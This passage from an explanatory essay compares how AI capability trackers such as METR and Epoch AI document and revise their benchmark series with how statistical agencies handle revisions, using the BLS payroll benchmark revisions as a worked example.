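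The closest thing to SDMX is the shared format in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Each record covers one run of one evaluation and has blocks for who ran it and how the record was collected, which model was tested and how the evaluator accessed it, the settings, and the results. An optional block holds the model's answers to individual questions. Such details can change a score. Evaluators have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, because they used different evaluation software. Similarly, the same loss on the same text gives Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 5.5 or 8.8, depending on whether the software divides by tokens or words.

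By May 2026, the project's public collection had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 AI benchmarks. Many of these results come from software that converts existing leaderboards and test logs, so the total isn't good evidence of wide adoption, and the records can contain only what the original evaluators wrote down. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often the sources fill in each field, counting each of 31 reporting formats equally. The sources always name the model, but they give the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, 23 percent of the time and the number of samples behind the margin of error 30 percent of the time.

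The format can also reveal a problem without explaining it. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, Stanford's public evaluation suite, and compared the answers with the official ones. On one test, the two runs used different questions even though they followed the same recipe. On another, the official record for one model contained only empty answers, all scored zero. This would have been hard to spot from the average scores alone.

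*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) builds on these records to create something closer to a European quality report. Each card combines information about the test, the run and the model under headings that follow an evaluation from its design to its publication and later maintenance. The headings are drawn from 52 papers on evaluation practice. Software fills in the cards automatically from public sources, and the cards flag missing settings, thin documentation and scores that don't match.

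The team applied the cards to about 102,000 results, and 96.5 percent of them lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of its documentation fields filled in. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to check it against. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5 percent threshold in about half of the groups. Where a developer and an outsider had tested the same thing, the outsiders filled in 16.6 percent of the reproducibility fields and the developers none. These figures partly reflect what software can find in public documents, so some evaluators will have recorded more than they published, but that doesn't help someone reading the published score.

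*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for the reports that companies publish with new models, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its first version covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the checklist, a report should give the number and type of test questions, the exact version of the model, the safety measures that were active, the margin of error and a human score for comparison. It should also state what result would prove its conclusions wrong, which even official statistics rarely do.

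In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded reports on three leading models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report and another 8 were at best partly met. No report met the other 7, which included giving an example question. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the grades are a baseline, not a measure of how many companies follow it. The three reports were also among the most detailed of their time, and other companies had published too little to grade.

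In one of their cases, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59 percent on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers used the version they recommend, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but to interpret the equal scores, a reader would also have needed to know that the other version was harder and that the easier one might no longer separate the two models.

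In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also released draft guidance, AI 800-2, on testing language models with automatic scoring. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as a voluntary guide whose three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A separate document, AI 800-3, addresses METR's problem with its population of tasks. Evaluators often confuse a model's score on a fixed set of questions with its likely score on the wider class of questions that the set represents. Using data from 22 models on three AI benchmarks, NIST showed that evaluators can often measure the uncertainty more precisely with a better statistical model.

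NAAIMES, a network of government bodies that test AI, built on the NIST draft in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. The paper advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they start, list what the definition leaves out, and record every change to the procedure. If a model does the grading, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results or how to test agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. For agents, it refers readers elsewhere, including to METR's own protocol. METR's series is therefore largely outside the most widely agreed government guidance.

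Nearly all of this is voluntary, and there is no count of how many evaluators follow the NIST or NAAIMES documents. Two developments could help. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as NAAIMES notes, though it applies to developers and not to trackers. In September, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) announced that the UK AI Security Institute, which makes one of the most widely used evaluation programs, had begun working with the coalition of researchers behind the shared records and the cards. If evaluation software recorded the settings by default, evaluators would not have to remember to report them.

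None of these AI standards includes a release calendar, and they give little guidance on how to continue a series after its tests change. The shared records come closest, because Batzner and colleagues never overwrite an accepted record. They handle errors through separate corrections and retractions, so users can still see the original. A tracker could document a series properly by using these records for the individual results and a SIMS-style sheet for everything else.

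### Publishing the method and protecting the test

The usual objection to this openness is that public tasks can end up in developers' training data, which ruins the test. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), holding back a small part of the test isn't enough, because a developer can use the published tasks to generate many similar ones. Evaluators would have to keep most of the test secret.

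Statistical agencies solve a similar problem by publishing the method and protecting the individual records. Price statisticians publish the categories of goods in the index, the weights and the formulas, but keep secret which shops they visit and which products they price there. A government that knew could press those shops to keep the prices of those products low, and the index would fall while other purchases became more expensive. This is why it mattered that Argentina's commerce secretary wanted the names of the shops.

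In an AI series, the tasks are like the shops. A tracker can publish the population of tasks, the rule for choosing them, the number of each kind, the scoring procedure, the human times, and each model's result on each task, with the task identified only by a code number. METR already publishes most of the human times and task-level results, and outsiders have made good use of them. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, could have done their analysis without reading the tasks.

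Readers need some idea of what the tasks are like. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or ability to plan. They argue that publishing one question keeps most of the benefits of a private test. If publishing even one real question would be dangerous, ISED suggests giving a made-up example and explaining how the evaluators built and checked the set. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing its statement in the report.

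Agencies also let approved researchers who need more than the published tables analyse individual records in secure facilities, where staff check the results before anything leaves. ISED proposes similar levels of access for AI, with general information for the public and more detail for trusted bodies and for developers who have to fix a weakness. In July 2026 NIST (2026) started a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in an isolated environment, so the hidden tasks never have to go to the developers' servers.

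If the tasks are private, outsiders can't find the faulty ones, even when the methods are published. METR found confusing descriptions, scoring errors and loopholes in some of its own tasks when it updated the suite. Someone from outside METR should be able to read the private tasks and report on their quality, as auditors examine a company's accounts without publishing them.

Agencies keep census answers secret for decades because disclosure could still harm the people who gave them, but a test question only needs protecting while it is in use. The OECD publishes some of its PISA questions after a round of testing and keeps others back so that it can compare the next round with the last. METR could likewise publish its retired tasks so that outsiders could check whether its past scores were fair. Developers would probably train on the retired tasks, so the ones still in use would have to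 be different enough that this training did not help much.

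## How do statistical agencies plan and explain revisions?

When a tracker replaces old tasks, the people who run it have to decide what to do about the scores they have already published. Statistical agencies routinely make similar decisions because many of their most important numbers change after publication.

Agencies revise figures mainly because people want them before all the data are in. A central bank that sets interest rates next week needs to know how many people employers hired last month, while a researcher studying past recessions would rather wait for a complete count. The OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007) treats both needs as legitimate and warns that late figures can do as much harm as wrong ones. The IMF adds that limited resources keep agencies from collecting everything faster. Most agencies therefore publish an early estimate and revise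 it as more data arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revisions to jobs numbers* calls the first monthly jobs figure a "quick but lower-resolution snapshot".

### Four kinds of revision

Routine revisions add data that arrived too late for the first estimate and update the seasonal adjustment, which removes regular ups and downs such as Christmas hiring. Users don't need a special announcement each time if they know the schedule. The OECD recommends a short, easily found statement of when to expect revisions and why, and a cycle that stays much the same from year to year. Eurostat adopted a general revision policy in 2023 and describes the policy and practice for each subject in its metadata.

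Re-anchoring brings a series into line with fuller records, such as a census or tax data. In the EU's national accounts it happens every five years, usually together with improvements in method. Eurostat classes it as a major revision, so users are told about it well in advance, including its likely size if possible.

Changes of method or definition can alter the whole history of a series. The OECD suggests making major changes every four to six years, because users who keep having to rebuild their databases lose the benefit of better figures. *Guidelines on communication of major statistical revisions in the European Union* (2007), from the CMFB, a committee of European statistical offices and central banks, sets minimum notice periods for major revisions of all kinds. Agencies announce them at least a quarter ahead for annual and quarterly figures and at least a month ahead for monthly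 ones, giving the reasons, the date, and the variables and periods affected. When an agency publishes the revision, it also estimates the effect on the main figures and points out any breaks in the series. The American rule of announcing changes of method three reports ahead gives users of monthly figures about three times as much notice.

Eurostat can't announce corrections of errors in advance, so it sets deadlines for making them. If a news release contains a wrong headline figure, staff correct it immediately, contact the journalists who received the original, and post a new version marked "revised" with an explanation. They correct other significant errors by the next regular update, which comes twice a day, and minor ones within 30 working days. One test of significance is whether the error could damage Eurostat's reputation, which is slightly odd because an error that nobody complains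 about may still mislead people.

Users need to know why a figure was revised. If an agency revises the unemployment rate up by half a point because late answers came in, more people were out of work than it first thought. If the same revision comes from a new definition, the labour market may not have changed.

### One month of American jobs

The monthly count of American jobs comes from a survey of employers, separate from the household survey that produces the unemployment rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* puts the sample at about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. Each reports how many people were on its payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month.

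The Bureau of Labor Statistics has only 10 to 16 days to collect employers' answers for its first estimate of monthly job numbers. In 2012 it had received 73.1 percent of answers in time, according to *Revisions to jobs numbers*. The Bureau's slides give an average of 68.3 percent for 2020 to 2023, rising to 89.0 percent by the second estimate and 92.8 percent by the third. The Bureau assumes that employers who have not yet answered are hiring and firing like those who have, and revises the figure if the late answers differ. New firms take months to enter the sample, so the Bureau uses a statistical model to estimate how many jobs new and closing firms add or remove.

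The Bureau first estimated a gain of 228,000 jobs for March 2025. It revised this to 185,000 a month later and to 120,000 the month after that. The Bureau considers a monthly change statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, so the first estimate was clearly significant but the third fell just short.

The figure then stayed the same until the annual benchmark revision, when the Bureau re-anchors it to a nearly full count of jobs. The Bureau has done this since 1935, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The count comes mainly from the staff numbers that nearly all employers have to report every quarter to the unemployment insurance system. These reports arrive too late for a monthly figure, but they cover about 97 percent of the jobs that the survey is meant to measure. The Bureau fills in the rest from sources such as railroad retirement records.

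On 9 September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) gave a preliminary estimate that the survey had put employment in March 2025 about 911,000, or 0.6 percent, too high. According to the Bureau, this was probably because some employers had reported more staff to the survey than to the insurance system, and because those who didn't answer the survey had fewer staff in the insurance records than those who did. The second cause is non-response bias, which also affects the British Labour Force Survey.

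The Bureau left the official series unchanged until it had the final figure in February 2026. The final error was 862,000 jobs, or 0.5 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The average error over the previous ten years, ignoring direction, was 0.2 percent. After seasonal adjustment, the revision lowered the March 2025 employment level by 898,000.

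The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the insurance records to correct the level in March of each year. *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) explains how the Bureau adjusts the other eleven months. The Bureau assumes that the error built up at a steady rate since the previous March, so the correction grows by the same amount each month. For an error of 862,000, that amount is about 72,000. For the months after March, the Bureau starts from the corrected level and adds the survey's monthly changes again, with updated estimates for opening and closing firms.

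The Bureau also recalculated the seasonal adjustment, so the correction's effect on the adjusted figures varied from month to month. The gain for March 2025 fell by 53,000, to 67,000, which is less than a third of the first estimate. The correction assumes that the error built up at a steady rate. If most of it arose in the autumn of 2024, the corrected series has the right level for March but the wrong gains for the months before it.

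Employment changes so slowly that an error of half a percent can account for most of a year's growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) lowered the estimate of jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, an average of 15,000 a month. It also changed the January 2025 figure from a gain of 111,000 to a loss of 48,000.

In the same release, the Bureau changed its model of new and closing firms to use current survey answers every month. Making all these changes at once spared users several separate disruptions but made it harder to tell how much each one contributed. The Bureau did publish the figures for every month of 2025 from before and after the revision, so anyone could see the total effect.

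The next re-anchoring looks much smaller. On 28 August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimated that the employment figure for March 2026 was 79,000 too high, or 0.1 percent. The final revision is due in February 2027. One small revision isn't enough to show that the new model works better.

### Measuring the revisions

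Under the European code of practice, agencies should regularly analyse their revisions and use the results to improve their sources and methods, as Ireland's statistical office, the CSO, explains. To do this, they need the old figures as well as the new. The table below shows payroll growth for four months, in thousands of jobs, across seven releases. Each column is part of a vintage, the series as it stood on one publication date.

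| Month measured | Apr 2025 release | May 2025 | Jun 2025 | Jul 2025 | Aug 2025 | Sep 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 228 | 185 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 67 |
| April 2025 | – | 177 | 147 | 158 | 158 | 158 | 108 |
| May 2025 | – | – | 139 | 144 | 19 | 19 | 13 |
| June 2025 | – | – | – | 147 | 14 | −13 | −20 |

Each row shows how the estimate for one month changed, and each column shows what the public knew at a given time. The August column contains the estimates from the report that led President Trump to dismiss the Bureau's commissioner.

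Two averages summarise the revisions:

revision = later estimate − first estimate

mean revision = sum of the revisions ÷ number of months

mean absolute revision = sum of the revisions, ignoring minus signs ÷ number of months

From the first estimate to the third, the revisions for these four months were −108,000, −19,000, −120,000 and −160,000, a mean of about −102,000. The mean absolute revision was also about 102,000, because every revision was downward. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' mean revision was −20,000 and its mean absolute revision was 48,000, because upward revisions in some months partly offset downward ones in others.

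The mean revision measures bias. If it stays well away from zero, the first estimates have a persistent error in one direction, which American agencies are supposed to correct under Directive 3. The mean absolute revision measures the average distance between first and later estimates, regardless of direction. First estimates could have no bias and still be too rough to use.

Ten months of 2025 have both a first and a third estimate, and the Bureau revised all ten downward, by 57,000 on average. These revisions were not unusually large. The mean absolute revision has been 51,000 since 2003 and was 61,000 from 1979 to 2003. Since 2003, the Bureau has revised its estimates upward by 8,000 on average. In 2021 the average upward revision was 159,000, so that year's first estimates made the recovery look much weaker than it was.

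The result also depends on which later figure the analyst uses. The mean revision for the four months in the table is −131,000 when measured against the February 2026 vintage instead of the third estimate. An agency that reported only the revisions between its monthly estimates would leave out the error that re-anchoring corrects.

Some revisions are large compared with the quantity being measured. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, covers American gross national product, an older measure similar to GDP, from 1974 to 1984. Annualized quarterly growth averaged 2.9 percent, and the typical revision was 1.6 percentage points. Some early estimates showed the economy growing when it was shrinking, or the reverse.

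### News and noise

A large revision does not necessarily mean the agency did a poor job with the first estimate. In 1986, the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro asked whether anyone could have predicted the revisions to GNP from what was known when the first estimate came out.

A revision is called news if nobody could have predicted it when the first estimate was published. The agency made the best use of the data it had, and the figure changed because new data arrived. If someone could have predicted the revision, the first estimate contained noise, meaning avoidable measurement error, and the agency could have published a better number on the same day.

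Suppose that a clerk copies figures from forms and sometimes misreads them, so that each first estimate is the true value plus a random error. An unusually high first estimate is then more likely than not to contain a positive error, and will probably come down later. Under news, a high first estimate is as likely to go up as down. A regression can tell the two apart:

revision = a + b × first estimate + unexplained part

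Under pure news, a and b are both zero. Under noise, b is negative:

b = −(variance of the errors) ÷ (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

If the errors vary as much as the true values do, the slope b is −0.5, so a first estimate 2 points above average will be revised down by 1 point on average. Analysts can also add other information that was public at the time, such as share prices, to the regression and check whether it helps to predict the revision. The software described in *Revision analysis tool with JDemetra+ version 3.x algorithms*, which draws on Eurostat's technical reports, runs such tests automatically.

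Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, found large errors in early GNP figures. When the first estimate showed no growth in a quarter, one could be only 80 percent confident that the final annual rate would fall between −2.8 and +2.8 percent. But they could not forecast the revisions, so they concluded that the early estimates made full use of the available information. Their result doesn't hold for every series. With David Runkle, they had earlier found that first figures for the American money supply did contain noise, and other economists found the same for industrial production and for an index of leading indicators.

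The payroll figures are a mixed case. Between January 2023 and November 2025, 34 months have both a first and a third estimate. Fitting the regression to them gives, in thousands of jobs:

revision = −21 − 0.07 × first estimate

The slope is not distinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.25 to 0.12. So the Bureau was about as likely to revise down a low first estimate as a high one, which is consistent with the revisions being news. But the average revision over those months was −34,000, which is too large to attribute to chance. Subtracting 34,000 from every first estimate would have brought the estimates closer, on average, to the third ones.

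This would have been hard to know in advance. In January 2023, the latest full years had been revised up a lot (2021) and hardly at all (2022), so subtracting anything would have looked arbitrary. A bias visible only in hindsight is weak evidence that the statisticians were careless. If it lasts several years, though, they ought to look for the cause, and the new model of firm openings and closings may be part of the answer.

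### Keeping the old numbers

Economists learned to keep old figures rather than let revisions overwrite them, even though most users want only the latest. Revised data can give a false picture of what people knew at the time. In June 2025, the published figures showed an average gain of 135,000 jobs a month from March to May. The figures published in February 2026 show 63,000 for the same months. An economist who used the later figures to judge a decision made that June might criticize officials for ignoring a slowdown they could not have seen.

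The same problem affects forecasting. A method that predicts recessions well in today's data may depend on revised numbers that did not exist when the forecasts would have been made. The economists Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built a real-time data set at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, with snapshots of the main American economic series as they stood at successive dates from 1965 onwards. They used it to rerun some well-known economic studies on different vintages of the data, and several of the results changed.

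The archive also lets anyone detect an unannounced change to an old figure by comparing two vintages. The San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* notes that the Philadelphia and St. Louis Feds both keep every release of the payroll figures. Keeping copies outside the Bureau helps because an agency under pressure could tamper with its own archive.

### Joining an old series to a new one

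Statisticians re-anchor a series by moving the old figures towards the fuller records, which they assume are closer to the truth. When an agency replaces a price basket, the old basket is out of date rather than wrong, so the agency uses linking to continue the series without treating the change of basket as a change in prices.

Linking needs a period in which the agency calculates both versions. Suppose the old index stands at 150 in the overlap year, and the new index starts that year at 100 and rises to 110 a year later. The linked value for the later year is:

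150 × (110 ÷ 100) = 165

The linked series rises by 10 percent, as the new index does. Going straight from 150 on the old index to 110 on the new one would have looked like a 27 percent fall. The agency could instead divide the old series by 1.5, so that it reaches 100 in the overlap year, and the percentage changes would be the same.

Linking works best when the old and new indices move together during the overlap. Suppose the agency had also calculated both indices one year earlier, when the old one stood at 144 and the new one at 93. Over the next year, the old index rose by about 4 percent and the new one by about 7.5 percent. Linking in the earlier year would give 144 × (110 ÷ 93), or about 170, instead of 165. Neither answer is wrong, but the agency should choose the link year by a rule published beforehand, so that nobody can pick the year with the more convenient result.

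After an index has been linked many times, a value such as 165 no longer corresponds to the cost of any particular basket, and only the rates of change are meaningful. Small differences between versions can also build up. Eurostat says statisticians typically update an index's weights every five years, so a 50-year series may have about ten links. If the old and new versions measure things that are too different, or if they never overlapped, linking would hide the break. The OECD advises agencies to explain the break instead.

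### Whether revisions damage trust

The OECD argues that revisions need not damage public trust. It notes that people who already distrust the government may suspect it of changing a figure to avoid criticism or satisfy a lender. If an agency publishes the schedule and the reasons beforehand, they can see that the change would have happened whoever was in power. This is sensible, but the OECD offers no measurements to support it.

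Some experiments have tested whether people trust a number less if they know it is uncertain. Ana Galvão and James Mitchell showed members of the British public an official estimate of GDP, with or without information about how much it might change. Those who got the information were less likely to take the figure at face value, but they did not trust the data less. Anne Marthe van der Bles, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the statement was in words instead of numbers.

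These results are a good reason to publish margins of error and typical revisions next to first estimates. They are less helpful for understanding what happens after a big revision. Unlike volunteers reading about GDP in an online experiment, people may by then have made decisions based on the old number, and politicians may have something to gain from attacking the new one.

The September 2025 announcement shows how easily the public can misunderstand even a careful explanation. The Bureau stated that the figure was preliminary and that it had not updated the official estimates, but the television station WRTV's *BLS revises job numbers after overcounting 911,000 positions* presented it as a revision that had already happened. The final overcount was about 49,000 smaller. The year before, the preliminary figure was 818,000 and the final one 598,000. The Congressional Research Service notes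 that the preliminary figure attracted attention from Congress.

Announcing a preliminary estimate is probably still better than waiting for the final figure, although waiting would avoid such headlines. If the Bureau waited, banks and government forecasters would spend another five months relying on a number that the Bureau's own statisticians believed was far too high. If the preliminary estimate leaked during that time, the Bureau would also seem to have been hiding it. The Bureau could improve its early announcements by printing the typical gap between its preliminary and final figures beside the headline number.

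## How have AI capability series been revised so far?

AI trackers also change numbers they have already published. In 2026 METR, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis each changed how they calculate their main series, and METR also corrected an error. METR and Epoch AI both describe their updates as periodic, which doesn't commit them to a particular date.

### METR's larger task suite

In January 2026, METR replaced its original series, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. METR changed 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The main aim was better estimates for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one.

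METR also switched its testing software at the same time, from its own program to one from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9 minutes to 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, and the changes had no consistent direction across the five models. METR concluded that most of the revision came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. A statistical agency that changed its questionnaire and its interviewing software in the same month would need a similar test.

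METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the old series. The table shows seven of these models in order of release, with horizons in minutes.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
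| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revisions lowered the estimates for both of the oldest models and raised those for all of the newer ones, which makes progress look faster even though the models are the same. The mean absolute revision is 30 percent, but the increases and decreases largely cancel out, so the mean revision is only 4 percent and the old estimates look unbiased on average.

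GPT-5 came out 21 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Its horizon was 16 times as long as that version's under the old suite and is 59 times as long under the new one.

### The change in the growth rate

METR summarises its series by the doubling time, the number of days in which the longest horizon doubles. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR described this as progress being 20 percent more rapid, but that figure is roughly the fall in the doubling time. The rise in the growth rate is larger:

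change in doubling time = 131 ÷ 165 − 1 = −21%

change in growth rate = 165 ÷ 131 − 1 = +26%

Time horizons grew about 4.6-fold a year under the old version and 6.9-fold under the new one. The doubling time is therefore about 21 percent shorter, which makes the exponential growth rate about 26 percent higher.

METR pointed out that the new doubling time lies within the old margin of error of 129 to 211 days, though only just. METR also noted that the margin describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the old tasks were still in the suite. A change this large is therefore more surprising than the margin suggests.

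Much of the change comes from the two GPT-4 models. Their horizons are a few minutes long, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found the difficulty curve nearly flat. A fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 is the biggest percentage revision in the table, but it corresponds to a small difference in ability. It counts as more than one doubling in the trend line, so it raises the growth rate more than it should.

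People outside METR treated the new version as evidence about AI progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and took this as a sign that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away. The old suite had already shown growth of roughly tenfold a year since 2024, so the revision did not create the speed-up. But a reader comparing a December chart with a February one could not have told how much of the difference came from new models and how much from new tasks.

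*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis from November, suggests that the growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. Varying the assumptions about how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every case, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's change of tasks had cut the doubling time by 21 percent, so the choice of tasks seems to matter more for the trend than the human times do. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might still matter.

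### An error and a ceiling

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. When the software fitted a curve to each model's passes and failures, it penalized steeper curves more heavily. This technique, called regularization, keeps a fit from following noise too closely, but METR had not meant to use it here, and it made every curve too shallow.

A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so the data give a better estimate of the upper part of its curve than of the point where it crosses 50 percent. If the curve fitted to those successes is too shallow, it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, which lengthens the model's horizon. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so the same error shortens its horizon. The mistake therefore exaggerated progress, and correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent, as METR explained in a note later that month.

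On 20 February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. A later correction reduced the estimate to just under 12 hours, a difference equal to about five weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

This was close to good statistical practice. METR logged the correction with a date, and in a note it compared the old and new estimates for every model and explained the cause. The log entry is one sentence long and has no numbers, so a journalist who read only the log would not have learned how large the error was.

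The log also omits the largest revision between March 2025 and May 2026, the change to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, although the page offers both versions and links to the announcement. Of the log's 17 entries in that period, 15 add models.

By then the strongest models METR tested were close to the limit of what its suite could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours and called the test nearly saturated. The estimate had also become oddly sensitive to how tasks were scored and which were included. METR's note describes an experiment in which counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the horizon by 40 percent,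 to about 7 hours.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the series, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Within about four months, the suite that METR had enlarged in January could no longer measure the best models reliably. The warning was right, but it was also a sign that the series could no longer show how fast those models were improving.

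### The November tasks

METR published results from new tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

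That doubling time is about 110 days, and whether it is faster than before depends on the comparison. It is shorter than the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023, but longer than the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. Both news reports compare it with a doubling time of four months on the original chart. METR's headline figure in March 2025 was about seven months, for the period since 2019. Each figure may be right for its own period and tasks, but readers need to know what those are.

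Both suites measure difficulty in human time, so METR can draw them on one chart without conversion. The January revision is a reason for caution, because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent when METR changed only the tasks and software. If the line jumps where the new tasks begin, readers can interpret the jump only if several models have horizons from both suites. Those models must be strong enough for the long tasks to tell them apart, but their horizons must be below the old suite's 16-hour limit. Few models meet both conditions, and the best candidates, such as Opus 4.6, have some of the widest intervals.

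Some of the new tasks cannot join the series. METR asked models to design evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. These results are informative about judgement, but they don't give a task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A statistical agency would publish them as a separate series, much as it publishes job vacancies separately from unemployment.

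### Epoch's sliding scale

Epoch AI's capability index changes more often than METR's series, because its old scores can move whenever new results come in. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as models improve. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20 percent to 80 percent. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

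Epoch AI's software estimates every model's capability together with every benchmark's difficulty and slope. Suppose an old model scored 50 percent on a benchmark with an estimated difficulty of 140. If results from newer models raise that estimate to 142, the old model's index also moves towards 142, even though nobody has retested it. Epoch AI tells readers that values may shift in this way.

The raw capabilities have no natural unit, so Epoch uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as anchors, fixed at 130 and 150:

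index = 130 + 20 × (raw score − raw score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (raw score of GPT-5 − raw score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Suppose the anchors' raw scores are 1.0 and 2.0. A model with a raw score of 2.5 then gets 130 + 20 × 1.5 ÷ 1.0 = 160. If new data raise GPT-5's raw score to 2.2, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, but the model at 160 falls to 130 + 20 × 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 155, even though its raw score has not changed.

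Five points is a large difference on this scale, since Epoch estimated when it launched the index that a gain of that size roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The effect is largest for the models people care about most, because they are furthest above the anchors. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. If the raw gap between the two anchors turned out to be 10 percent wider and nothing else changed, that record would become 170.

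The ranking of models would stay the same, so the index is still a good way to tell which model is stronger. But statements about fixed values, such as the date on which a model first passed 170, could become wrong. Epoch also says it may revisit the anchors, which would be like changing the base year of a price index. That does no harm if it rescales the whole history at once and everyone knows about it.

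In the autumn of 2026, Epoch made a bigger change by switching to a Bayesian method. The old method found the values that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores. The new one produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, with a probability for each. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: the margins of error are better justified, and readers can compare models directly. For example, Epoch can count how often one model scores higher than another across thousands of plausible versions of the results.

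Tim H (2026) soon criticised the new method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, posted on LessWrong on 17 November. The method's formula never predicts a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9 percent. Recording it as 99.99 percent would make the model look stronger. More models reach perfect scores every year, so this choice will matter more with time. Epoch publishes its method and code, so outsiders can test such choices.

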